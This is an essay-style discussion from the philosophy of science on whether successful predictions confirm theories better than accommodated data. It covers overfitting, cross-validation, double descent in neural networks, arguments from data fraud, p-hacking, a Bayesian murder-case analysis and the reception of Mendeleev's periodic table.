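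McIntyre (2026) similarly argues in *Parsimony and Overfitting* that scientists have strong inductive grounds for preferring simpler models when the data are noisy, because complex models tend to fit the noise. The grounds are much weaker when the data are not noisy in this way. He is criticizing philosophers who cite science to justify preferring simple philosophical theories. He argues that when philosophers' intuitions are unreliable, the cause is usually a systematic bias, which a simpler theory does not correct.

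In practice, nobody knows how to count the adjustable parameters of a large theory. Douglas and Magnus note that a Newtonian description of one system has a definite number, but Newtonian mechanics in general does not. They think this makes prediction more useful. Scientists can adjust a theory until it matches the known phenomena, much as a curve can follow errors in the data. Without a parameter count they can't calculate an Akaike score, so the best check is whether the theory gets other phenomena right. But this is only an analogy with overfitting, and Akaike's mathematics does not support it.

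### Holding back data

Annie can get most of the benefit of Penny's prediction without waiting for new data. She can set some of her data aside, fit a theory to the rest, and see how well it predicts the data she set aside. Statisticians call this cross-validation. *Fitting Over & Under* describes the leave-one-out version, in which she drops one data point, fits the model to the others, records the error in its prediction of the missing point, and repeats this for every point.

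With the six spring readings, she can compare a straight line with a wavy curve that passes exactly through whichever five readings remain:

| Reading left out | Error of the line (mm) | Error of the wavy curve (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 weight | 0.2 | 31.0 |
| 2 weights | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| 3 weights | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 4 weights | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 5 weights | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| 6 weights | 1.6 | 31.0 |

The line is wrong by 1.2 millimetres on average and the wavy curve by 13.4. The last row is Penny's prediction, which Annie has reproduced, along with five others, after seeing all the readings. Each omitted reading is use-novel for the curve fitted to the other five, even though Annie already knew it. If prediction helps only by guarding against overfitting, it does not matter that Penny made her forecast first.

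The Akaike score uses the same data to fit a model and to assess it, and applies a penalty to correct for the double use. Some scientists apply the null support thesis to models, as a rule against using data twice. Steele and Werndl, in *Model-Selection Theory*, argue from a case in climate science that this rule is too crude. The Akaike score is a clear counterexample when its assumptions hold, because the penalty removes the unfair advantage of double use, so no data has to be set aside.

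Cross-validation can still go wrong. If Annie tries a thousand kinds of curve and keeps the one with the smallest average error, that error will probably be lower than the curve's error on new readings, for the same reason that Mayo distrusts a search through twenty factors. Annie can reduce the problem by setting aside further readings until she has chosen a curve. Other people can't easily check that she did so, but they can see that Penny didn't use the data she predicted, because it didn't exist yet.

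Held-back data also share any fault that runs through the whole data set. If the student's ruler is 5% too short, every reading is about 5% too high, and a line fitted to some of the readings will predict the others very well. Cross-validation cannot reveal such a fault, but repeating the experiment with a different ruler would. Peterson, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, extends Hitchcock and Sober's approach to psychology and recommends both cross-validation and replication.

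### Networks that fit everything and still forecast well

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland used neural networks to make a point much like Hitchcock and Sober's. A neural network is a computer model with many numbers that are adjusted as it trains on examples. As Douglas and Magnus describe it, Churchland discussed a network trained to tell rocks from explosive mines by their sonar echoes. If the network has too much internal structure, it can memorize the training examples and then fail on new echoes. A smaller network cannot memorize them all, so it has to find a general pattern.

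Modern neural networks often break this rule. They can have far more weights than training examples and fit those examples exactly, errors included, yet still do well on new ones. In *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, the AI researcher Evan Hubinger explains a discovery by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues. As they made their models larger, the error on new data at first followed the usual textbook pattern, falling and then rising as the models began to overfit. But once the models were just large enough to fit the training data exactly, further increases in size brought the error down again. Belkin and colleagues found this pattern, now known as double descent, in decision trees and in simple networks that recognize handwritten digits.

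The spring example shows that an exact fit can be harmless. Suppose we add a needle-thin spike to the straight line at each measured weight, just long enough to reach the reading. The resulting curve passes through every reading, errors included, but gives the same forecasts as the line almost everywhere else. The wavy curve forecast badly because it strayed far from the line at weights that weren't measured, and a curve can fit the readings exactly without doing that.

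It also suggests why a larger model can do better than one just large enough to fit the data. Exactly one curve with five coefficients passes through the five readings, and it is a bad one. With fifty coefficients, infinitely many curves pass through them. Some are much worse, but others stay close to the line, so the forecasts depend on which one training tends to produce.

Counting parameters is therefore a bad way to judge such models. Suppose a network with a million weights learns to sort 50,000 pictures into ten kinds. Even if it gives every correct answer a probability of 100%, so that its log-likelihood is 0, the highest possible, its Akaike score is −1,000,000. A model that ignores the pictures and gives each kind a 10% chance has no adjustable parameters, and it scores about −115,000. Blind guessing thus scores far higher than a network that may sort new pictures very accurately.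 Akaike's mathematics is sound, but it assumes that data are plentiful compared with parameters, and here there are twenty parameters for every picture.

One response keeps the preference for simplicity but measures simplicity differently. In *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger argues that larger networks can be simpler than smaller ones. Among networks that fit their training data exactly, the larger ones forecast better, and he attributes this to the biases of the training procedure. If those biases roughly amount to a preference for simplicity, the larger networks must be simpler. But this measures simplicity by how well the networks forecast, so a judge would need a separate measure to tell in advance which network will forecast well.

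Another response concerns the assumptions built into a model before it is fitted to any data. According to Chicago Booth, Polson and Sokolov analyze double descent in Bayesian terms and argue that classical measures of complexity can mislead because they ignore the starting assumptions that constrain a large model. A model may have thousands of parameters, but if its starting assumptions make large values of most of them very improbable, those parameters will take large values only when the data strongly support them. Their work covers simpler mathematical models, though, not the huge networks in which researchers have seen double descent most clearly.

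*To select or not to select?* (2026) gives similar advice for statistics in general. It accepts that choosing a smaller model can reduce overfitting, but argues that when this helps, the larger model may have started from poor assumptions, such as ones that give too much probability to absurd forecasts. It recommends instead keeping the large model and choosing assumptions that keep its forecasts sensible however many parameters it has.

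The abstract *What is overfitting?* distinguishes two meanings of the word. In the first, a model overfits if it does much better on its training data than on new data. In the second, it overfits if a simpler model would forecast better. A network that fits noisy examples exactly and still forecasts well may overfit in the first sense but not in the second. Hitchcock and Sober need something close to the second sense, because Penny's success matters as a sign of better forecasts, and a gap between performance on old and new data is harmless if no available rival forecasts better.

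The large networks do count against Hitchcock and Sober's use of parameter counts to tell whether a theory is overfitted. The Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham's razor* (2025) treats the success of complex AI models as a broader challenge to the preference for simple explanations. McIntyre's premise that complex models tend to fit noise also needs qualifying, since some fit noise without forecasting any worse.

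But Hitchcock and Sober's main suggestion still holds, which is that accommodation is defective only when the scientist's methods fail to guard against overfitting. A training procedure that favors smooth curves is one such guard, and sensible starting assumptions are another. A judge who cannot tell whether these guards have worked is in much the same position as one who does not know how Annie built her theory. The judge can find out by testing the network on examples that were not in its training data. If the training data included copies of the test examples, a network that had merely memorized them would also pass.

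## Dellsén and Syrjänen: accommodation can be the safer evidence

Hitchcock and Sober worry that Annie may have distorted her theory to fit the data. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodation also has an advantage of its own, because Penny could have biased the later data. She had already committed herself to her theory when the second part of the data came in, and if she took those readings herself, she had a motive and an opportunity to make them agree with it. Annie had no theory to protect when she took her readings.

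### Dellsén's argument from fraud

Researchers have sometimes made their data agree with a theory they already held. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön invented the results of semiconductor experiments that never took place, and was exposed in 2002 because he had used identical random noise in different data sets. Andrew Wakefield altered and left out data in a study that claimed to link the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. René Blondlot was probably sincere when he announced in 1903 that he had discovered N-rays, a kind of radiation that supposedly made electric sparks slightly brighter. More than 40 other French scientists reported seeing the effect, but N-rays do not exist. Dellsén counts all three cases as data fraud, including Blondlot's self-deception, because the reports misled people.

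Dellsén first argues that such fraud is less likely when a theory accommodates its data. Schön, Wakefield and Blondlot each had a hypothesis before they reported their results, and each stood to gain from results that fitted it. A scientist who gathers data before the theory exists cannot skew the data in its favor. If she later wants a theory that fits the data, she can honestly change the theory until it does. So learning that a theory accommodated its data is a reason to trust the data more.

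Dellsén then argues that more trustworthy data give the theory more support. Bayes' rule, in the form used so far, treats evidence as certain once it comes in. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for evidence that may be wrong. If D is the proposition that the reported data are accurate, then

new P(H) = P(H given D) × new P(D) + P(H given not-D) × new P(not-D)

Suppose a theory has an 80% chance of being true if the data are accurate and a 30% chance if they are not. A judge who is 98% sure the data are accurate should give the theory a probability of 79%. If she is only 90% sure, because the scientist who reported the data was hoping for that result, she should lower that to 75%.

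Dellsén's proof requires three conditions:

- If the data are accurate, they support the theory equally well whether it predicted or accommodated them. The same holds if the data are inaccurate.
- The theory is more probable if the data are accurate than if they are not.
- The judge has more confidence in the data if the theory accommodated them.

The first condition sets aside every advantage that predictivists claim for prediction. Dellsén defends this as a way to isolate one effect, much as physicists ignore friction when they study collisions. The argument depends mostly on the third condition. Accommodated data can also be wrong, through honest error or because someone falsified them for an unrelated reason, but Dellsén replies that predicted data carry those risks too, plus the risk that someone was tempted to rescue a theory.

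The third condition fails if the judge gathered the data herself, since she then knows whether anyone tampered with them. It may also fail if other researchers could easily check the data, because a cheat would expect to be caught. Dellsén thinks such easy checks are becoming rarer, and that the condition usually holds. In a 2009 analysis of surveys, about 2% of scientists admitted they had fabricated, falsified or modified data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had.

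### How much a little fraud matters

Replying to an earlier version of the argument, Syrjänen objects that outright fabrication is too rare to matter much. In the example above, an extra 2% risk of fraud would lower the theory's probability by only one percentage point.

But a small risk of fraud matters much more when the prediction would otherwise be astonishing. Calling ten coin tosses correctly raised the chance that the subject had a reliable method from 1 in 1,000 to 51%. Suppose there was also a 2% chance that she would alter the record to match her calls. Before the first toss, she was then 20 times as likely to be a cheat as a genuine forecaster. A record of ten correct calls fits both equally well, so the chance that her method is reliable rises only to about 5%. Her eleventh call deserves 52% trust instead of 75%. That is still slightly more than the call of the subject who only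 watched deserves, but most of the advantage of prediction is gone.

Scientists sometimes suspect that a prediction has succeeded too well. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance implied that yellow peas would outnumber green ones by three to one in the second generation, and he reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher concluded from such close agreement that someone had falsified the data from most of the experiments, though he suspected an assistant rather than Mendel. Dellsén points out that Fisher would have had no reason to be suspicious if the data had been gathered independently of the laws.

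### Why both sides can be right

Dellsén accepts that some form of weak predictivism is probably true. Prediction can be a sign that the theorist's method is reliable, while accommodation is a sign that the data are accurate. Which sign is more useful depends on what the person judging the theory already knows. If she is sure how reliable the method is but has not checked the data, accommodation is better evidence overall. Prediction is better if she took the measurements herself but knows nothing about the method. Usually she is unsure of both the method and the data, and Dellsén sees no general way to tell which advantage is larger.

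Dellsén defines prediction by whether the theorist used the data, but the argument from fraud depends on whether the data were collected before the theory existed. The astronomers who measured Mercury's orbit before general relativity cannot have adjusted their figures to suit it, even if relativity predicted those figures in Dellsén's sense. Data older than the theory therefore have the advantage, whether or not the theorist used them. The temporally novel evidence that Popper and Lakatos valued is the most exposed to the fraud that worries Dellsén.

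Even old data may not be entirely safe. Choi objects in *Preregistration and Predictivism* that scientists who have not yet settled on a theory still prefer some results to others. They may want a surprising hypothesis that journals will publish, or one that suits their research programme. This weakens Dellsén's practical suggestion that climate scientists should tell the public both how well their models fit past measurements and how well they forecast. Dellsén thinks that not even a determined skeptic could reasonably call the older data fraudulent. The people who took those measurements could not have favored a model that did not yet exist, but a skeptic might still say that they expected warming.

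Choi also argues that predictions can be made just as safe. Researchers can preregister a study by publicly recording their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect the data, so they cannot quietly change the analysis if the results disappoint them. Schön could still have invented results to match a registered plan, but Choi replies that journals that require registration often require the raw data too, which makes invented figures easier to detect.

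The evidence that preregistration works is mixed. Choi reports that researchers often depart from their registered plans, and that one study found no sign that registration prevents the practices it is meant to stop. The evidence is better for Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. These studies report positive results less often than ordinary studies. If the format made no difference, more than 90% of the hypotheses in ordinary studies would have to be true, and those studies would have to detect more than 90% of real effects, neither of which is plausible. So a prediction can lose much of the disadvantage Dellsén describes, but preregistration alone is not enough.

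### Bad practice on both sides

Dellsén's critics and supporters can agree that fraud is only the extreme case. Syrjänen compares the more ordinary ways in which researchers can mislead themselves or others:

| Practice | What the researcher does | Which kind of evidence it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Fits the chance errors in the data | Accommodation |
| Hypothesis hunting | Searches many factors and builds a hypothesis on one that stands out | Accommodation |
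| Fudging | Contorts the theory to make it fit | Accommodation |
| P-hacking | Keeps the hypothesis but tries different analyses until the result is statistically significant | Prediction |
| Suppressing evidence | Leaves out failed predictions or unsuccessful studies | Prediction |
| Fraud | Invents or alters data to confirm the hypothesis | Prediction |

Predictivists have mostly written about the first three. Syrjänen argues that they cannot show prediction to be safer without also counting the others, and the others are common. In a survey of social and personality psychologists, 66% admitted that they had at least once looked at their results before deciding whether to collect more data, and 58% that they had dropped data after checking how this affected the outcome. Across several surveys, mostly of psychologists, 43% admitted that they had at least once presented a hypothesis they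 formed after seeing the results as if they had held it all along. These figures don't measure how often researchers do such things, and the psychologists in the first survey said they did them rarely or never.

Syrjänen also cites a simulation by Murphy and Aguinis of how much two of these practices exaggerate an effect whose true size is 0.20. They assumed samples of 100 people, ten results to choose from, and 40% of researchers misbehaving. When those researchers picked the results that best supported a hypothesis they already had, the average reported effect rose to 0.258. It rose to about the same level, 0.264, when they looked for a new hypothesis among similar results. Looking for a new hypothesis exaggerated the effect much more when 80% of researchers did it and could search every effect in their field. The reported effect then rose to 0.417, compared with 0.316 for picking results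 to support an existing hypothesis.

Hunting through data for patterns is also less dangerous where scientists know enough to recognize an implausible result. If a data set happened to show that confident people are more indecisive, psychologists would probably dismiss it as a coincidence. In a field with little agreed theory, researchers can more easily find a plausible explanation for a coincidence.

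Predictions can mislead even when every researcher behaves well, if journals publish only the successes. Syrjänen cites an estimate that 9% of the hypotheses tested in social psychology are true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 predictions, of which 90 are true, and detect 80% of the real effects. They will confirm 72 true predictions. Chance will also produce a significant result for 5% of the 910 false ones, or about 46. If journals publish only these successes, nearly 40% of the published predictions will be false. One form of p-hacking, stopping data collection as soon as a result becomes significant, can raise the rate of false successes from 5% to 20%. That would produce 182 false successes, compared with 72 true ones.

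Syrjänen concludes that prediction and accommodation are roughly equal in this respect, and that accommodation may even be safer at present. The evidence for equality is thin, since it comes mostly from psychology and neighboring fields, and nobody has measured all the practices together. But it is enough to show that predictivists can't assume that prediction is safer. Syrjänen recommends larger samples and repeated studies by independent researchers, which help against both kinds of bad practice.

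### A murder in a park

Surveys can suggest how common bad practice is, but a judge usually has to decide about a single case. In *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, Mortera and Thompson (2025) analyze a case closely based on a real prosecution in Long Beach, California, in which Thompson advised the defense.

Someone stabs a drug dealer to death in a park at night. A police officer saw the defendant running away, and the defendant's clothes had the victim's blood on them. A local resident saw nobody else nearby. The defendant refused to answer police questions, but his lawyer suggests that a third man was the killer and the defendant only witnessed the attack. The defendant then says the killer was "a huge Samoan guy". Only about 1% of the city's residents are Pacific Islanders, but a consultant finds that an unidentified DNA profile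 from the scene is about 300 times more probable if it came from a Samoan than if it came from someone else.

Mortera and Thompson analyze the case with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which facts affect the probability of others. They chose the probabilities in each item's table by judgment. They start with a 50% chance that the defendant is guilty. The flight, the blood, the absence of anyone else and the silence are all more probable if he is guilty, and together they raise the probability of guilt to 97%.

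The defendant's claim about the Samoan initially raises the probability of his guilt to 99%. A guilty man might invent such a story, whereas an innocent man would tell it only if he had happened to see a member of a very small group. The DNA report then lowers the probability to 84% if nobody knows whether the defendant had heard about it when he made the claim. The probability is 36% if he had not heard about it and over 90% if he had.

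The gap comes from the probabilities that Mortera and Thompson give to his blaming a Samoan when the DNA supports the story:

| | He is guilty | A Samoan did it | Someone else did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He did not know of the report | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| He knew of the report | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Before the claim and the DNA, the odds of guilt are about 38 to 1. If the defendant is innocent, there is a 1% chance that the killer was Samoan, and the DNA is 300 times more probable in that case. So if he did not know of the report, the two new pieces of evidence are roughly 60 times more probable if he is innocent (0.01 × 300 ÷ 0.05). This lowers the odds of guilt to about 0.6 to 1, a probability of a little under 40%.

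A guilty man who knew of the report would be certain to blame a Samoan, so the 0.05 becomes 1. An innocent man who saw someone else might also blame a Samoan, which adds 0.99 × 0.5 to the figure for innocence. The evidence is now only about 3.5 times more probable if he is innocent, and the probability of guilt is about 91%. The DNA alone would have brought it to about 90%, so his statement doesn't lower it.

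The result depends heavily on the 5% figure. Mortera and Thompson considered using 1%, the share of Pacific Islanders in the city, but chose a higher figure because a liar might think of a stereotype of Samoan men as big and tough. With 1%, the same rough calculation puts the probability of guilt at about 11% if he did not know of the report. The exact probabilities are open to dispute, but whether he knew of the report matters a great deal with either figure.

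### Which was shaped to fit which

If the defendant spoke first, his statement is the old evidence and the DNA report is the new evidence. If the report came first, the labels are swapped. Each sequence contains one old item and one new one, so the labels don't explain why his story is more believable when he spoke first. It also doesn't matter when anyone learned about the blood or the flight, because the probabilities of those facts don't depend on when the lawyers formed their theories. Mortera and Thompson conclude that the order of theory and evidence matters only when one could have influenced the other.

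This also helps with a disagreement about p-hacking, which Choi calls accommodation disguised as prediction and Syrjänen treats as a fault of prediction. A researcher can p-hack by dropping inconvenient readings so that the data fit the theory, or by revising the theory after seeing the data, for example by narrowing the hypothesis to the group of people for whom it happened to work. The researcher might call either result a successful prediction, but someone checking the work would need to look for different things in each case.

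A precaution can sometimes rule out one kind of influence but not another. A forensic examiner who knows that an eyewitness has identified the suspect may be quicker to conclude that his fingerprints match, so a laboratory can keep that information from her. But this doesn't stop a detective from building his theory of the crime around the fingerprints. Anyone judging a match between a theory and evidence therefore has to consider whether someone could have shaped the theory to fit the data, as well as whether someone could have shaped the data to fit the theory.

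## Whether prediction still matters once a theory can be inspected

Suppose a judge knows that some data are genuine, has a full statement of the theory that fits them, and has read the theorist's reasons for proposing it. She then learns that the theorist did not use the data to build the theory. A strong predictivist thinks she should trust the theory more. Dellsén finds this mysterious, because the main accounts of what justifies a belief give no weight to how someone designed a hypothesis.

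A weak predictivist thinks that learning that a theory predicted the evidence helps only if it is a sign of something the judge has missed. On this view, as Dellsén points out, the advantage comes from receiving the information. A judge who never hears how the theorist worked can't conclude anything from it. So if prediction still matters after a full inspection, the inspection must have missed something.

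### Lipton's fudging argument

Peter Lipton thought that judges can miss flaws in the theory itself. Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, first rejects a more popular argument for favoring prediction, which he thinks confuses the theorist with the theory. He imagines his elder son shooting an arrow into a bull's-eye on the side of a barn, while his younger son shoots at another barn and then paints a bull's-eye around the arrow. The younger boy deserves less credit for archery, and a theorist who accommodates data seems to have done the same. Lipton replies, much as Howson did to Giere, that different data would have counted against the theory whether it predicted the data or was built to fit them.

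He has more sympathy for an argument about choice. Scientists can't choose the data that already exist, but they can choose which of a theory's predictions to test. If they want to persuade their colleagues, they will choose precise tests that add variety to the evidence. This explains why predictions as a group tend to be better evidence, but not why any one observation would have been better evidence if the theory had predicted it. The argument also gives the judge no reason to ask about the theory's history, since she can see how precise and varied the data are.

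Lipton's fudging argument applies to single observations. Scientists want theories that are simple and fit a wide range of data, but it is hard to achieve both. A theorist who already knows an awkward result may add a complication to fit it, perhaps without noticing. One who doesn't know the result can't tell what complication to add, so she uses the simplest theory available. Lipton compares her to the doctor in a double-blind drug trial, who judges the patients more reliably because he doesn't know which received the drug.

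The judge may miss complications even if she looks for them herself, because people can't always tell whether an adjustment fits naturally with the rest of a theory, and theorists are especially likely to misjudge their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Lipton distinguished the support scientists think a theory has from the support it really has. Knowing that a theory accommodated its data can warn them that the two may differ.

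Nobody can have fudged a theory to fit a result it predicted, but a theory built to fit the result may be fudged. That warning matters less the better the judge is at spotting fudges. Suppose 30 of every 100 accommodating theories are fudged, and she catches 80% of those without rejecting any sound theories. She then accepts 6 fudged theories and 70 sound ones, so about 8% of the theories she accepts are fudged. If she caught 95%, the figure would be about 2%.

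Syrjänen doubts that fudges often escape notice. In psychology and management research, several writers have complained about authors who form a hypothesis after seeing their results. They describe contorted theories, vague concepts, and measurements that don't match the theory, but they call these signs obvious. One warns authors that journals reject such papers. Syrjänen adds that Lipton never gave an example of a fudge that fooled scientists.

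The critics' confidence is weak evidence, since they can report only the fudges they noticed. Finding out how many they missed would require another method, such as testing published accommodations on new data. Still, Lipton had to show that judges miss enough fudges to matter, and he did not.

Syrjänen also argues that a fudged hypothesis can do little harm because it is usually narrow. An example is the claim that prejudice raises self-esteem only among black women aged 50 or more. Even if this is false, it can mislead people about only a small group. But fudging can also protect a broad theory, as when Ptolemy's epicycles helped keep a false account of all the planets in use for more than a thousand years.

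### White's archer

Roger White's argument is about the theorist's reliability, which a judge may be unable to assess even if she finds no flaw in the theory. It avoids a mistake in a common defense of prediction. According to that defense, if someone built a theory to fit a datum, this explains the fit, but otherwise only the truth of the theory could explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory implies a datum as a matter of logic, and nothing about its construction could explain that. What does need explaining is that the theorist chose a theory that implies the datum. White argues as follows:

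1. The theorist chose a theory that implies the datum.
2. One possible explanation is that she designed it to do so.
3. Another is that her choice was reliably aimed at the truth, meaning that whatever led her to the theory gave her a good chance of finding a true one.
4. If she designed the theory to imply the datum, the fact that it does so is no evidence that her aim was reliable.
5. If she did not, the fit is evidence that her aim was reliable, and therefore that the theory is true.

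White compares the theorist to an archer whose target is the truth, which suggests an answer to Lipton's objection about the painted bull's-eye. The credit belongs to the archer, but when nobody can see exactly where the arrow landed, the archer's skill is a reason to think it landed near the target. The argument does not imply that theorists who accommodate data have poor aim.

White's two explanations leave out luck, which is a serious rival explanation if many of the theories a theorist might have chosen imply the datum. Syrjänen develops this worry from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's comparison of science to natural selection. Over a long period, many scientists propose theories, keep the ones that succeed and discard the rest. Some theories will succeed by luck, like the one person in 1,024 who calls ten coin tosses correctly, and someone judging a successful theory may never hear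 about the failures, even after studying the theory closely.

So far, White's argument closely resembles Maher's argument from reliable methods. But White also claims that prediction would keep some of its advantage for a judge who had all the evidence and background knowledge of the scientific community. He argues that good theorizing depends on scientists' rules for weighing evidence, their senses and their instruments. A judge may know what these are without knowing exactly how reliable they are, and successful predictions are evidence that they work.

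Some invented numbers show what this claim amounts to. Suppose reliable reasoning has a 90% chance of leading to a theory that fits an unused result, and unreliable reasoning has a 10% chance. Suppose also that a theory that fits has an 80% chance of being true if the reasoning was reliable and a 10% chance if it was not. The probability of the theory then depends on how far the judge trusted the reasoning beforehand:

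| Initial confidence in the reasoning | Theory accommodated the result | Theory predicted the result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 73% |
| 90% | 73% | 79% |
| 99% | 79.3% | 79.9% |

The advantage falls from 28 percentage points to less than one, and it would disappear only if she were certain about the reasoning. White is surely right that scientists are never completely certain of it, but a judge who is nearly certain can ignore an advantage this small.

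A judge who can follow the reasoning step by step can also ask, as Worrall does, whether the result is needed to reach the theory. If the premises lead to the theory without it, the result supports the reasoning as well as a prediction would have. The theory's history matters only when part of the reasoning can't be written down and repeated, such as an experienced chemist's sense of which analogies to trust.

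White presents his view as strong predictivism because he thinks prediction's advantage remains even with full information. Dellsén classes it as weak, which seems more accurate, since on White's account prediction matters only as a sign of reliable aim. White's argument does show that someone can have all of a community's evidence without knowing how reliably the community reasons.

### Barnes on endorsement

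Barnes agrees that a success can reflect well on a scientist, but he thinks we should look at the evidence on which she endorsed the theory rather than at how she built it. To endorse a theory, in his sense, is to publicly give it a fairly high probability. A result is novel if she endorsed the theory without relying on observations of that result. He considers it an advantage that endorsement comes in degrees, since a scientist who endorses a theory more strongly also predicts its consequences more strongly.

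This partly answers Barnes's own worry that predictivism makes a theory's support depend on its author's biography. The judge no longer has to know how the author came up with the theory, but still has to know what evidence the endorser relied on.

Barnes calls a judge a pluralist if she treats other scientists' opinions as evidence, and an individualist if she relies only on her own assessment of the scientific evidence. In his main examples, a judge named Eva hears from either Peter, who endorses a theory without relying on a certain result, or Alex, whose endorsement relies on that result.

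Peter and Eva can take the place of the two doctors in Keynes's example. Before the drug trial, Peter says there is a 70% chance that the drug lowers blood pressure. Eva has not read the animal studies, but she trusts Peter, so she infers from his endorsement that he has some good reason for it. The trial then finds that blood pressure falls. Suppose this result was certain if the drug works and had a 20% chance if it doesn't. The probability that the drug works then rises from 70% to about 92%. Barnes adds that the success confirms the background beliefs behind Peter's endorsement, such as the belief that the animal studies are a good guide to patients.

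If Alex says 70% after seeing the trial, Eva should not raise that figure to 92%, because he has already taken the trial into account and she would be counting it twice. The case is harder if Alex says 92% after seeing the trial. If Eva trusts the two men equally, she should conclude that Alex also has good reasons beyond the trial, since otherwise he would have given a lower figure. Syrjänen thinks this problem is fatal to Barnes's account, and agrees with Harker that Barnes has shown only that scientists should prefer theories endorsed by reputable people.

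The objection is convincing if Eva trusts both men completely. If she has some doubts, the two men still differ, because the trial could have shown Peter's confidence to be misplaced before Alex had committed himself to anything. Peter's success therefore gives her a reason to trust his judgment that she does not have for Alex's. But this is the argument from reliability again, so endorsement does not give a separate reason to value prediction.

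Barnes also assumes that competent scientists don't endorse theories without sufficient evidence. Clark Glymour objects that the history of science is full of endorsements that now seem premature, and Jarrett Leplin suggests that backing a theory before anyone has tested its predictions may discredit the endorser. Eva therefore needs to know roughly how cautious Peter usually is before she can learn much from his 70%.

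If Eva reads the animal studies and can assess them as well as Peter can, his endorsement adds nothing. She learns just as much from the trial about whether animal studies are a good guide to patients, no matter who endorsed the drug first. So Barnes's argument applies to pluralists but not to individualists. He thinks scientists have good reason to be pluralists, because they may not know all the relevant evidence or may be unsure what it shows.

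### Collins, Harker and what inspection leaves out

When Collins rejected the epistemic value of prediction in a 1994 paper, he was attacking the claim that prediction is better in itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. He accepted that learning that a theory predicted its data can give us an extra reason to believe it, because it reveals something about how the theory is structured or related to the data. White even said that this view, known as weak predictivism, "is not controversial".

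Harker wrote in 2008 that "it is time to leave predictivism behind", although he too conceded that some weak versions may be correct. He worried that the label leads people to think predictive success matters more than other signs of a good theory, such as endorsement by reliable scientists. According to Syrjänen, Harker also complained that weak predictivists had done little to show that prediction compares well with those other signs.

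The complaint is reasonable, because Lipton, White and Barnes each describe something that a successful prediction can indicate, but none shows that prediction is the best indicator available. A judge who can check a theory's simplicity, repeat its derivation or consult several independent experts may learn more from doing so than from asking which data came before the theory. But the complaint has less force when she has no better way to check. Douglas and Magnus concede that predictivism looks weak if we assume perfect information, and reply that scientists never have it.

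Scientists can have a whole climate model in front of them and still not know why it matches the past climate. Some of the processes that affect the climate are too small, too complex or too poorly understood for a model to represent directly. Modelers use free parameters in place of these processes, and choose values that make the model agree better with past records. The tuned model may then match the past because it represents the climate well, or because its errors happen to cancel out. The parts of the model interact in such complicated ways that often nobody can tell which.

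The philosophers Mathias Frisch and Eric Winsberg argue that when a climate model fits data that weren't used to tune it, it is somewhat more likely to represent the climate well. Syrjänen rejects most arguments for prediction but accepts this one, though he emphasizes that the support is modest. Modelers tuned their parameters under past and present conditions, and nobody knows how well those values will work at much higher carbon dioxide levels. A model could therefore correctly predict every measurement of today's climate that wasn't used for tuning and still be wrong about a warmer climate.

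A judge may have a climate model's complete program and all the data, yet be unable to work out why the model succeeds. Climate scientists therefore also rely on well-understood physics and on agreement between models, and some have called for experiments to trace a model's successes to particular components. If scientists could show that a success came from a sound treatment of clouds, for example, and not from errors that cancel out, it would matter much less whether they had tuned the model to the data it matched.

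## What the history of science shows

We know whether many older theories held up, whereas nobody can yet check a climate model's projections for the end of the century. The history of those older theories bears on whether scientists gave extra credit for predictions and whether the theories that predicted well were true. The two answers could differ, because scientists may have given prediction more or less credit than it deserved.

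In *Dynamics of Theory Change*, the historian of physics Brush (1995) asked whether scientists give more weight, other things being equal, to temporally novel predictions than to deductions of known facts. Historians had rarely addressed this question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found such a preference only in the reception of Mendeleev's periodic table, and not in that of general relativity, Hannes Alfvén's theories about plasma in space, or the big bang.

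### Mendeleev's missing elements

By the middle of the nineteenth century chemists knew more than 60 elements but had no accepted way to order them. Dmitri Mendeleev listed them by atomic weight and found that similar chemical properties recurred at intervals, which he called the periodic law. He arranged the elements in a table so that similar ones lined up, but in some places this worked only if he left a gap. In his first table, from 1869, he put a question mark and an atomic weight in each of three gaps. In 1871 he named the missing elements and described them in detail.

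| Mendeleev's name | Weight he gave in 1869 | Present name | Measured weight | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eka-aluminum | 68 | Gallium | 69.2 | Lecoq de Boisbaudran, 1875 |
| Eka-boron | 45 | Scandium | 44.6 | Nilson, 1879 |
| Eka-silicon | 70 | Germanium | 72 | Winkler, 1886 |

De Boisbaudran found gallium by studying its spectrum, without knowing about Mendeleev's prediction. He measured its density as 4.7 grams per cubic centimeter, but Mendeleev had predicted about 6. De Boisbaudran then realized that sodium had contaminated his sample, measured again, and got 5.9.

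Maher argues that these successes changed chemists' minds in a way that only predictivism can explain. In 1871, Mendeleev's forecast of germanium rested on 62 known elements, and chemists were skeptical. After gallium and scandium were discovered, it rested on 64, and they expected him to be right again. Two more elements add little evidence to 62, so Maher concludes that chemists were impressed because Mendeleev had predicted these two. He adds that chemists had previously thought little of looking for patterns among the elements, and that when John Newlands presented one in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried arranging them alphabetically.

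Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, doubt that opinion changed in this way. Maher's main evidence is that the Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, before anyone had found germanium. But Mendeleev shared the medal with Lothar Meyer, who had published much the same table without predicting any new elements. The citation praises the "marvellous regularity" among elements that chemists already knew and never mentions gallium or scandium. Scerri and Worrall also point out that a German translation of Mendeleev's 1869 paper appeared at once, which suggests that chemists took him seriously from the start.

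The medal is therefore poor evidence for Maher's view. Opinion of such patterns did improve, since Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* records that even Newlands received the Davy Medal in 1887, but his medal doesn't show why opinion improved.

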